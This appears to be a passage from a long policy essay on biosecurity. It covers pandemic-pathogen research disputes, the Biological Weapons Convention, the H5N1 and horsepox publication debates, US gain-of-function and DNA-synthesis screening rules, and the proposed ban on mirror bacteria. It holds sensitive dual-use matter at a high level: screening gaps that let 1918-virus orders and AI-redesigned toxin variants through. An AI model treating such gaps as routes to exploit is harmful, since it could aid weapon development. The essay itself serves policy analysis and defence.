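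Esvelt also worries about publication, because nobody can withdraw a genome once it is online. Animals carry many viruses, and he thinks we are safer because hardly anyone knows which of them would spread well among people. If a laboratory showed that a particular virus could cause a pandemic and published its genome, thousands of people with the skill to make viruses would learn of a new weapon. He therefore wants a treaty against experiments that identify such viruses, modelled on nuclear test bans. He also criticised DEEP VZN, a $125 million American project to look for unknown viruses in wildlife, which the government ended early in 2023.

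Nobody knows how likely a person with the necessary skill would be to start a pandemic, but there is better evidence that one release can spread a pathogen worldwide. In 1977 an influenza strain that had vanished in the 1950s returned and circled the globe. Its genes had barely changed in twenty years, so most virologists think it came from a freezer, perhaps through a vaccine trial. That strain was fairly mild. The 1918 influenza was far worse, but it still killed less than 3% of humanity, well below Bostrom's 15% threshold for devastation. An engineered virus might kill more, but that is an extrapolation. Esvelt's argument is strong for a disaster that kills millions, but more speculative for a threat to the whole species.

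### The skill that papers leave out

Critics of Esvelt usually reply that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by working beside someone who already has it. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley described how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon from one plant to another. Even with the written instructions and a team of specialists from the old plant, the new one needed years to get the process working. By this reasoning, a lone attacker with a downloaded paper should have more trouble than a superpower did.

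Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack. The cult had plenty of money, its own laboratories and several years without police interference. Its chief biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. In 1993 members released what they thought was deadly anthrax in Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Later genetic tests matched the bacteria to a harmless strain that vets use to vaccinate animals.

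Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, and several colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of the cult for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). They found that a lack of practical skill hampered its biological programme, which supports the sceptics. But they compared relying on such failures to playing Russian roulette, because another group might make fewer mistakes. The cult's biologists worked with anthrax and botulinum toxin, neither of which spreads from person to person, so their record is little evidence of what a competent virologist could do with a contagious virus. Esvelt points out that someone with Endo's training would have much better tools today.

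Some people already have the skill to carry out a biological attack. In 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, infecting 22 people and killing five, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone didn't prove the case against him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was one of the few people the government trusted with anthrax, and restricting everyone else's access would not have stopped him.

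AI models may be able to supply some of the missing skill. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt harmless tasks of the kind virologists perform. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core tasks, against about 7% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. This result may be weaker support for the tacit-knowledge argument than it appears, because a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, found that the models often gave the novices incorrect advice. Some novices may have failed because the advice was bad, not because advice can't replace practice. Models have improved considerably since mid-2025, and nobody has published a similar trial with the newer ones.

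### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. About 190 states have joined. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it lets no member keep such weapons, so the complaint that the treaty privileges some states does not apply. It has no inspectors, only a few support staff in Geneva.

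The Convention doesn't ban any organism outright, only keeping it for prohibited purposes, so a laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. A visitor might see the same equipment in both cases. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with the declared amount, but a scientist can grow bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy them before anyone arrives.

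The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, smallpox and plague as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Hindustan Times, investigators later mapped where the victims had been and found that the cases formed a line downwind of the plant. The outside world learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in 1992.

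Inspectors might have caught some of this. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq noticed that the country had imported far more laboratory supplies than its hospitals could use, and in 1995 the government admitted to a biological weapons programme. Those inspectors had sweeping powers because Iraq had just lost a war. When diplomats drafted a much weaker inspection scheme for the Convention, the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. The argument may have been right, but the rejection left the treaty with no way to check whether members comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that American intelligence agencies now say some states have active offensive programmes.

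The Convention still gives governments a clear rule to cite, and no state now openly claims a right to these weapons. But its drafters were thinking of armies, and nearly all later disputes have been about well-meaning civilian scientists.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 influenza mostly infects birds. By the end of 2011 it had killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections, although the true death rate was probably lower because mild cases go undetected. The virus rarely spread from one person to another. To find out whether it could evolve to do so, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin each made an altered virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research.

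Both groups submitted papers in 2011, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts. In 2005 the board had approved publication of the research on the 1918 virus that Kurzweil and Joy attacked, but in December 2011 it asked the journals to print the general findings of the new papers and leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. The board could not forbid publication, but the journals agreed to wait. In January 2012 about 40 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on work of this kind, which ended up lasting a year.

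The board reversed itself at the end of March. It had seen revised papers, and Fouchier had explained that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. It had also heard confidential evidence that the findings could help scientists watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. And nobody had found a workable way to give the withheld details only to health officials and vaccine researchers. A meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) had already favoured full publication for this reason. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. One of the six, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained in a letter that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result.

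The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export and told him he needed a licence to send the manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and got one. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set the ruling aside two years later on procedural grounds. Both papers had appeared in full by June 2012, so the attempt to restrict the details lasted about half a year.

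Nobody is known to have misused the papers since. They have also been somewhat useful, because laboratories now check new H5N1 samples for the changes the two groups identified, and did so when the virus spread through American dairy herds in 2024. Critics doubt how much this helps, because the same change can have different effects in different strains, and a warning does little good unless somebody acts on it.

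### Three years without funding

Accidents revived the dispute in 2014. Staff at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, the agency had sent out samples contaminated with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government storeroom. That October the White House stopped funding "gain-of-function" experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Such experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

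The same year, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working with a contagious and deadly influenza virus had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, a range too wide to be of much use in setting policy. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory, with its extra precautions, would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. That figure is hard to believe because it leaves almost no room for unforeseen mistakes.

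The pause stopped 21 projects. Officials later exempted ten of them, including five on MERS, a disease that was then killing people in Saudi Arabia and had no vaccine. Some MERS researchers were trying to produce mice that could catch the disease, so that they could test treatments. In December 2017 the government ended the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

### Horsepox by mail order

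David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, announced another contested experiment while that pause was still in force. His team had made horsepox, a virus that scientists believe is extinct in nature, from pieces of DNA bought from a company for about $100,000. Horsepox doesn't threaten people, but its close relative smallpox killed some 300 million in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated it.

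Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have officially kept smallpox. The horsepox work suggested that someone might one day get round this strict central control by making the virus from its published genome. Evans told a WHO committee that his project had required neither exceptional skill nor much money or time. His claim counts against the argument that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop most people, but Evans was one of the world's leading experts on poxviruses and was poorly placed to judge how hard a beginner would find the work.

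*Science* and *Nature Communications* rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after a committee on dual-use research decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. Evans and Tonix, the company that paid for the work, hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans argued that the result should surprise nobody, since other scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002.

Critics, including Inglesby and Esvelt, thought the paper helped potential attackers more than it helped doctors. The biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz questioned whether anyone needed the vaccine, and in 2019 US regulators approved a safer one developed without horsepox. On this evidence, the critics were right that the paper offered doctors little. It is unknown whether it did any harm. But if Evans had been denied publication, people would still have learned that the project had succeeded, and that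 may be the most useful part for an expert. A rule that applies only at publication comes too late, because by then the scientists have done the work and told their colleagues. To prevent this, the funder or the university would have had to object years earlier.

### The American rules of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to write a stricter policy. Officials suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

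The new policy came out in July 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that it replaces rules based mainly on lists of pathogens. The new rules can apply to any organism if an experiment might, for example, make it spread more easily or resist treatment, and the result could seriously harm society. Universities must assess all their life-science research, including work that nobody had considered risky. An independent federal body reviews borderline cases. Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years.

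The policy would bar government money for the Fouchier and Kawaoka experiments. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long campaigned against such work, notes this with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The policy also bars reviving extinct pathogens such as the 1918 virus, and making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life. It will not cover private research unless Congress passes a law.

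Even Lipsitch says in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the ways officials could apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, goes further and thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. She has no direct evidence of that motive, but vague rules with heavy penalties can have that effect anyway, because a university lawyer who can't tell whether an experiment is legal will probably advise against it.

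### What limits cost science

Many virologists object that restrictions slow work on vaccines and disease surveillance. The suspended tuberculosis projects are an example. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually cure it, so it would make a poor pandemic weapon, yet it kills more than a million people a year. The rules may have covered these projects because tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance. 虎嗅网 reports that officials also halted some antibody work that had no direct connection with a pathogen.

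An older set of rules gives a rough measure of how restrictions affect research. After the anthrax letters, Congress required background checks and registration for anyone who handled certain dangerous agents. Dias and colleagues (2010) compared publications before and after the rules, and found that American scientists went on to produce only half to a fifth as many papers on anthrax and Ebola per dollar of funding. The total number of papers still rose, because the government was spending much more. Some of the fall in papers per dollar may therefore be what happens whenever funding for a small field grows quickly, and the number of papers is an imperfect measure of useful results such as vaccines. Still, the loss would be large even if the rules caused only half of it.

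COVID-19 shows the value of open publication. Chinese scientists posted the virus's genome online on 11 January 2020, and two days later Moderna and US government researchers had settled on a vaccine design. They could work so fast because they had spent years studying related coronaviruses, including the one that causes MERS.

A narrow rule would have allowed nearly all of this. Esvelt's proposed treaty covers the search for viruses that could cause a pandemic but haven't yet, and the COVID-19 virus was already spreading by January 2020. The scientists' objection is much stronger against broad rules like those of 2026. It is also stronger where nobody can predict which experiments will be dangerous, because a narrow rule will miss some dangerous ones and a broad rule will stop a lot of harmless work.

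### How DNA companies check their orders

Most laboratories that need a piece of DNA buy it from a specialised manufacturer. Mehta and Hopkins call this step the key chokepoint, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Hardly anyone needs highly enriched uranium, but thousands of laboratories order DNA every day for harmless reasons. An authority therefore can't withhold DNA and has to pick out the few dangerous orders.

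Concern grew after researchers synthesized poliovirus in 2002. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter ordered part of the smallpox genome by mail, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, which also notes that buying components is only one step in a difficult task. Companies began to screen orders voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) write in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* that private software came first and that government guidance, also voluntary, followed in 2010.

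DNA suppliers screen orders by using software to compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Gammack, the chief executive of a supplier, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening is costly, delays some orders and sometimes means turning away business, while competitors that skip it can take the sale.

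That explains why DNA companies, unlike the software companies that fought the encryption controls, are asking for regulation. A legal duty would remove their rivals' advantage. Mehta and Hopkins warn that it could also entrench large companies, which can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. The companies' interest doesn't make them wrong, however. In June 2026 an open letter called for compulsory screening. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as DNA manufacturers and Nobel laureates, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). They saw "a real possibility" that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. Ossoff (2026), a US senator, quoted that passage to the White House.

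Most large suppliers, including the Chinese companies BGI and Tsingke, screen orders through an industry body called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Smaller suppliers screen less consistently. Even suppliers that screen may miss dangerous orders. When Esvelt's group tested 38 suppliers with the FBI's approval, 36 filled orders related to the 1918 virus that screening should have flagged.

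### Proteins that the software didn't recognise

AI protein design poses a new problem for DNA screening. Scientists use it to alter a protein's sequence while keeping its function, which is valuable in medicine. But screening software looks for resemblance to known dangers, so it might miss a redesigned toxin.

Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft tested this with several screening companies and published the results in *Science* in October 2025. Working entirely on computers, they used freely available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, then ran them through four screening programs. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that thousands got through. The researchers and the companies then wrote software updates, and the updated programs caught, on average,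 about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work.

The study did not show that any of these variants would be harmful, because nobody made the proteins. Many might have done nothing. The updates also help only with altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An AI might eventually design a harmful protein with no close relative in nature, and a database of known threats is a poor tool for recognising it.

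The researchers restricted access to the dangerous details, which nobody had managed with the bird flu papers. Horvitz, in *The Paraphrase Project*, dates their first internal report to October 2023, so the companies had almost two years to repair their software before the public heard of the problem. *Science* then agreed to leave the most sensitive data out of the paper. A nonprofit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, keeps the data and decides who may see them, so a private body now controls which scientists can check the work. Restricting access was much easier than it would have been in 2012, because those who most needed the details were a few screening companies, not every influenza laboratory in the world.

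### From voluntary screening to law

In 2024, the Biden administration set out a framework that would have required federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They took 18 months, and in the meantime it was unclear which rules applied.

The replacement came out on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it stronger than the framework in several respects. The federal standards agency, NIST, will test the screening software instead of relying on companies' claims about it. Suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in a customer's laboratory, must not run any job that approved software hasn't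 cleared. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Like the research rules, the policy binds only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens receives none. Terrorists presumably wouldn't have federal funding either, so the policy protects against them only if suppliers decide to screen all their customers, which Esvelt hopes they will.

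No country in this comparison has yet passed a law that makes every supplier screen:

| Place | Measure | Who must comply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive policy | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that sell to them | Issued, with duties phased in until October 2027 |
| United States | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Both pending in Congress |
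| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Every company that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Under negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | In use |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Private suppliers as well as public ones | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |

The European proposal has the heaviest penalties, at up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, but an American law could reach further. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers would have to screen to keep selling to them. They think this could reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders worldwide. The other half matters a great deal if attackers can choose among suppliers, because they may need only one careless supplier.

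Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) offer a partial answer to this in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen and 90% to catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want governments to keep enough information private that a criminal can't tell which suppliers are lax. Someone who has to guess risks a police investigation. This secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system works.

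Even perfect screening of DNA orders would cover only one route to a dangerous pathogen. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Gronvall points out that scientists can alter pathogens without ordering synthetic DNA, and she would rather see more money go to vaccines and hospitals. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, welcomes the move to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the funds to do its part. The policy also exempts benchtop machines that laboratories already own. It encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, and some of the machines will keep working for years.

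## Mirror life: restricting an organism that does not yet exist

Biologists argued about the horsepox paper after the virus existed. In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to start the debate earlier for mirror bacteria, which no laboratory can yet build. They asked that nobody create these bacteria, though some of the 38 had been working towards doing so.

### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

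Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but like a left and a right hand, they cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call this property chirality. Living things almost always use only one form of each molecule. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars.

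Handedness matters because the molecules in living things work by fitting together. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Katarzyna Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, compares them to gloves, because her left glove won't fit her right hand. People can taste left-handed glucose, for instance, but can't digest it.

A mirror bacterium would be an ordinary bacterium with all of these molecules reversed. Given suitable food, it would work as well as the original, because the two forms behave alike until they interact with other handed molecules. Evolution can't produce one, since it proceeds in small steps and would have to reverse everything at once. Scientists might be able to make one in a laboratory. Chemists have made large working mirror proteins and mirror DNA more than a thousand letters long, and biologists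 are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. If both kinds of work succeed, somebody could use the same methods to assemble a mirror cell.

### Why natural defences might fail

The warning came from Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, a short article in *Science* accompanied by a 299-page technical report. They first consider what a mirror bacterium could eat. It couldn't use most of the sugars and proteins around it, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. The common gut bacterium *E. coli* grows well on such nutrients alone, so a mirror *E. coli* should too. They think soil, water and animal bodies contain enough of these nutrients, and a genetic engineer could also enable the bacterium to consume ordinary glucose.

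Bacteria regularly get into healthy people through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system recognises them largely by the shapes of their molecules and kills them. To make most antibodies, it also has to cut foreign proteins into pieces, but in experiments, mirror proteins resist cutting and often fail to trigger antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked until it killed its host, even if it had no special means of causing disease. This is plausible because people born with severe immune deficiencies can die from microbes that rarely harm other people. Plants and other animals seem to have similar weaknesses, so one kind of mirror bacterium might infect many species, although scientists know less about immunity in plants and insects.

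Outside the body, the viruses that attack bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, because it can't read their genes. Microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics would not fit their targets. Adamala and colleagues fear that it could spread like an invasive species without predators, and evolve as it went.

Doctors could use a few existing antibiotics that don't depend on handedness against mirror bacteria, according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Chemists could also make mirror versions of other antibiotics, but antibiotics work much less well without help from the immune system, and nobody could treat every wild animal and every field of wheat. Scientists might release mirror viruses to attack the bacteria, but according to the technical report, as Hanks quotes it in *The Debrief*, this has "little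 realistic prospect" of averting the damage. If the worst scenario is right, mirror life threatens the human species more directly than an engineered influenza, because it could destroy crops and ecosystems as well as infect people.

### How certain the scientists were

The 38 authors worked in nine countries and included immunologists, ecologists, plant scientists and two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Kevin Esvelt and Thomas Inglesby, who had argued for limits on pathogen research, also signed. Most of the group had initially doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. They concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerges that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They included organisms designed to be unable to live outside a laboratory, because that safeguard might fail through evolution or human error, and another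 laboratory could remove it on purpose.

They gave no probability of disaster, but wrote that they "cannot rule out" a worst case of lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. Michael Kay, a biochemist and co-author, said in a statement quoted in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that they did not have enough information to estimate the risk definitively.

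Several steps in the argument could be wrong. The bacterium might find too little food to grow fast. White blood cells might still kill it, because they work partly by releasing bleach-like chemicals that have no handedness, though the cells would first have to detect it. British government science advisers have noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who builds mirror-image molecular systems, supported caution but told Chemistry World that he did not expect anyone to synthesise a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future (*Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*).

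A speculative risk can still be large enough to act on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mirror bacterium would be disastrous only if it grew well in the body, escaped the immune system and spread widely, and that each of these has an independent chance of 20%. The chance of all three is 0.8%. If the disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the expected death toll from creating the organism would be about 6.6 million. Anyone can produce an alarming figure by inventing a catastrophe and multiplying, so this calculation deserves attention only because laboratory evidence supports some of the steps and the world would give up little by not creating the organism.

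Scientists can also test parts of the argument without a living mirror cell, by measuring how fast ordinary bacteria grow in blood on nutrients without handedness and by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. Adamala and colleagues encourage the immune-cell experiments. But no experiment on components can show whether mirror bacteria would overrun an ecosystem, so a ban that lasts until somebody proves the organism safe could last indefinitely.

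### Why a limit looks achievable

Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists began asking for controls. Governments that had the bomb gained an advantage over their rivals and wanted to keep it. Nobody has a mirror bacterium, so a ban would not require anyone to disarm and would avoid the persistent complaint against the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it privileges states that already had the weapons.

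Mirror bacteria would also have few benefits. They could produce mirror molecules, but chemists can make those in other ways, and a proposal to use the bacteria as living medicines is even more speculative. Restricting them would therefore sacrifice far less than banning research on influenza or tuberculosis, which already kill people.

Building a mirror bacterium would take an estimated ten to thirty years and about half a billion dollars, according to The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*. James Smith, who directs the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund and was one of the 38, estimated on 80,000 Hours that it would cost $500 million to $1 billion. A project on that scale is easier to notice than a virologist ordering DNA. Still, dozens of governments and some billionaires could afford it, and the price will probably fall. Dario Amodei has argued that AI more powerful than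 today's could considerably shorten the work.

Some of the scientists calling for a ban had wanted to build a mirror cell themselves. Adamala was one of four principal investigators on a US National Science Foundation grant for research on mirror cells, according to Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass say they began working towards one around 2018, and that they do not call for bans often or lightly. They are more credible than most advocates of restriction because they were giving up their own project. The field was also small enough for its members to persuade one another, no company had much money at stake, and no government had tied its prestige to being first.

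David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that governments can easily change a technology's course while it is young, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it. The common answer is to watch and adjust. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that this would fail for mirror life, because there may be few reliable warning signs and containment could become impossible with the first successful experiment.

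Restricting the research is also the easier mistake to reverse. If the 38 are wrong about the danger, scientists lose some years of interesting research that they can resume later, but if they are right and somebody builds the organism anyway, nobody may be able to undo it. The same reasoning would justify banning almost any unfamiliar research if we ignored the harm caused by delay, which for a vaccine includes deaths. It is persuasive for mirror bacteria mainly because hardly anyone would suffer without them.

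### What is voluntary and what is binding

Most responses to the *Science* article have been advice. In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, for the fiftieth anniversary of a meeting on genetic engineering. Participants issued a statement asking that nobody create mirror life unless research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Slides posted by the National Academies quote a report in *Science* that "no one argued" at the meeting that the benefits outweighed the risks. Scientists discussed the subject again in Paris and Manchester that year, and in Singapore in September 2026.

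UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee then called for a precautionary global moratorium, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports, but the committee only advises. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to agree on red lines. This brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers has no legal force either. An international group of experts is drafting more detailed recommendations, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. The group's four leaders include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese research institute, but they serve as individuals and don't commit their institutions.

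Funders have more influence, since few scientists can work without them. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several in the United States have said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public funder has only added mirror biology to a list of topics that could be misused. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders coordinate to restrict money for the riskiest projects, which would make it harder for a scientist refused by one funder to find another.

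The strongest rule so far is the American ban on federal funding for dangerous research, which covers mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also requires universities that receive federal money to report each year any prohibited research they carry out with other funds, but it doesn't require them to stop. Purely private laboratories remain free to do such research. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to mirror bacteria only if they are meant as weapons. As of December 2026, there was no binding worldwide ban on creating mirror life.

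The moratorium has held so far, as Mint's columnist observes, but this is weak evidence that it works, because nobody could have built a mirror bacterium in those two years anyway.

### Where to draw the line

Mirror molecules are already useful in medicine. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so drugs made from them can last longer. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients with overactive parathyroid glands, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. The WHO says that mirror molecules are not a focus of concern, and Adamala and colleagues want no new restrictions on making them for research or medicine.

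The argument is about the steps in between:

| Step | What it would provide | Who would stop there |
|---|---|---|
| Individual mirror proteins and short strands of mirror DNA or RNA | Drugs, diagnostic tests, research tools | Almost nobody, though Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring sales of some ingredients |
| A mirror ribosome | A fast way to make many mirror proteins | Some scientists, according to the WHO |
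| A mirror genome, or an equivalent set of genes | The instructions for a mirror cell | Adamala and colleagues |
| A full set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell | Most of the cell's working parts | Adamala and colleagues |
| A living mirror organism | Something that can reproduce | Nearly everyone in the debate |

The mirror ribosome is the hardest case. Ribosomes make the proteins in a cell, and without a mirror version, chemists have to build mirror proteins by joining small pieces, which is laborious and limits the proteins' size. A mirror ribosome could make new medicines much easier to find, and on its own it can't reproduce. But a mirror cell would need one, and once a laboratory had it, making the remaining proteins might be quick and hard for outsiders to notice, which is a good reason to stop before building one. The loss to medicine depends on how far ordinary chemistry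 can go without the ribosome, and the WHO says only that better methods of synthesis "could" meet medical needs.

People also disagree about what sort of rule to write. Gérard Escher, an adviser to a Geneva foundation on science diplomacy, argued in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) for a few clear, narrow red lines instead of sweeping frameworks. In their Straits Times article, scientists at the National University of Singapore prefer scrutiny that increases as a project gets closer to a living cell. Gradual scrutiny can adapt to discoveries, but somebody has to judge how close each project is, and a cautious university may stop harmless work to avoid the argument. The tuberculosis projects that American officials suspended in 2025 show that this fear is realistic. A narrow line is easier to obey and enforce, but someone might find a way around it.

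The proposed restrictions would still allow much of the research needed to make a mirror cell. Early in 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Adamala and colleagues want such work to continue because of its scientific value. But as biologists get better at assembling ordinary cells, the scarcity of mirror parts will become the main obstacle to making a mirror cell, so limits on those parts will matter more.

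### Does a warning give people ideas?

A public warning about a weapon also draws attention to it. In *Inside Al-Qaeda's Hard Drive* (2004), the journalist Alan Cullison describes a 1999 memo he found on an al-Qaeda computer from Kabul. In it, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Critics of the *Science* article can reasonably fear that somebody will get the idea for a weapon from it in the same way.

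Secrecy was a poor alternative, though. The idea had been public for years, and in 2010 *Wired* ran an article by John Bohannon titled *Mirror-Image Cells Could Transform Science — or Kill Us All*. The people who most needed the warning were honest scientists already working towards the organism. They were scattered across several countries, and nobody could have persuaded them to stop without saying why. The essay *Biological risk from the mirror world* says the threat is avoidable only if it is common knowledge. Kalra and colleagues also think that secrecy is infeasible, because the materials and skills are available around the world, and that it would make governments suspicious of one another.

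The balance would be different for a virus. Someone who learns which virus could cause a pandemic may be able to make it with existing methods, whereas someone who learns about mirror bacteria still needs years of research and hundreds of millions of dollars. The warning about mirror bacteria therefore gives scientists a reason to stop now without giving a terrorist anything usable yet. That advantage will shrink as the technology improves, and it doesn't apply to publishing detailed methods.

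Governments are a more serious concern than terrorists. Kalra and colleagues warn that some governments might wrongly believe they could control mirror life as a weapon, or might pursue it because they suspect a rival of doing so. They want the United States to engage China early and to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are developing it. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, Parker, Crawford and colleagues (2026) ask governments to take the lead in explaining the risks to the public and to choose their analogies carefully, because calling the organism a doomsday weapon, for example, might make it attractive to some military leaders.

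### The pause of 1974

Biologists had held back from risky research once before. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents and join it to DNA that could enter *E. coli*. He postponed the experiment because colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might infect people and spread cancer.

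In July 1974, Berg and ten others, including James Watson and two inventors of the technique, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause was voluntary, and, as far as anyone knows, scientists observed it.

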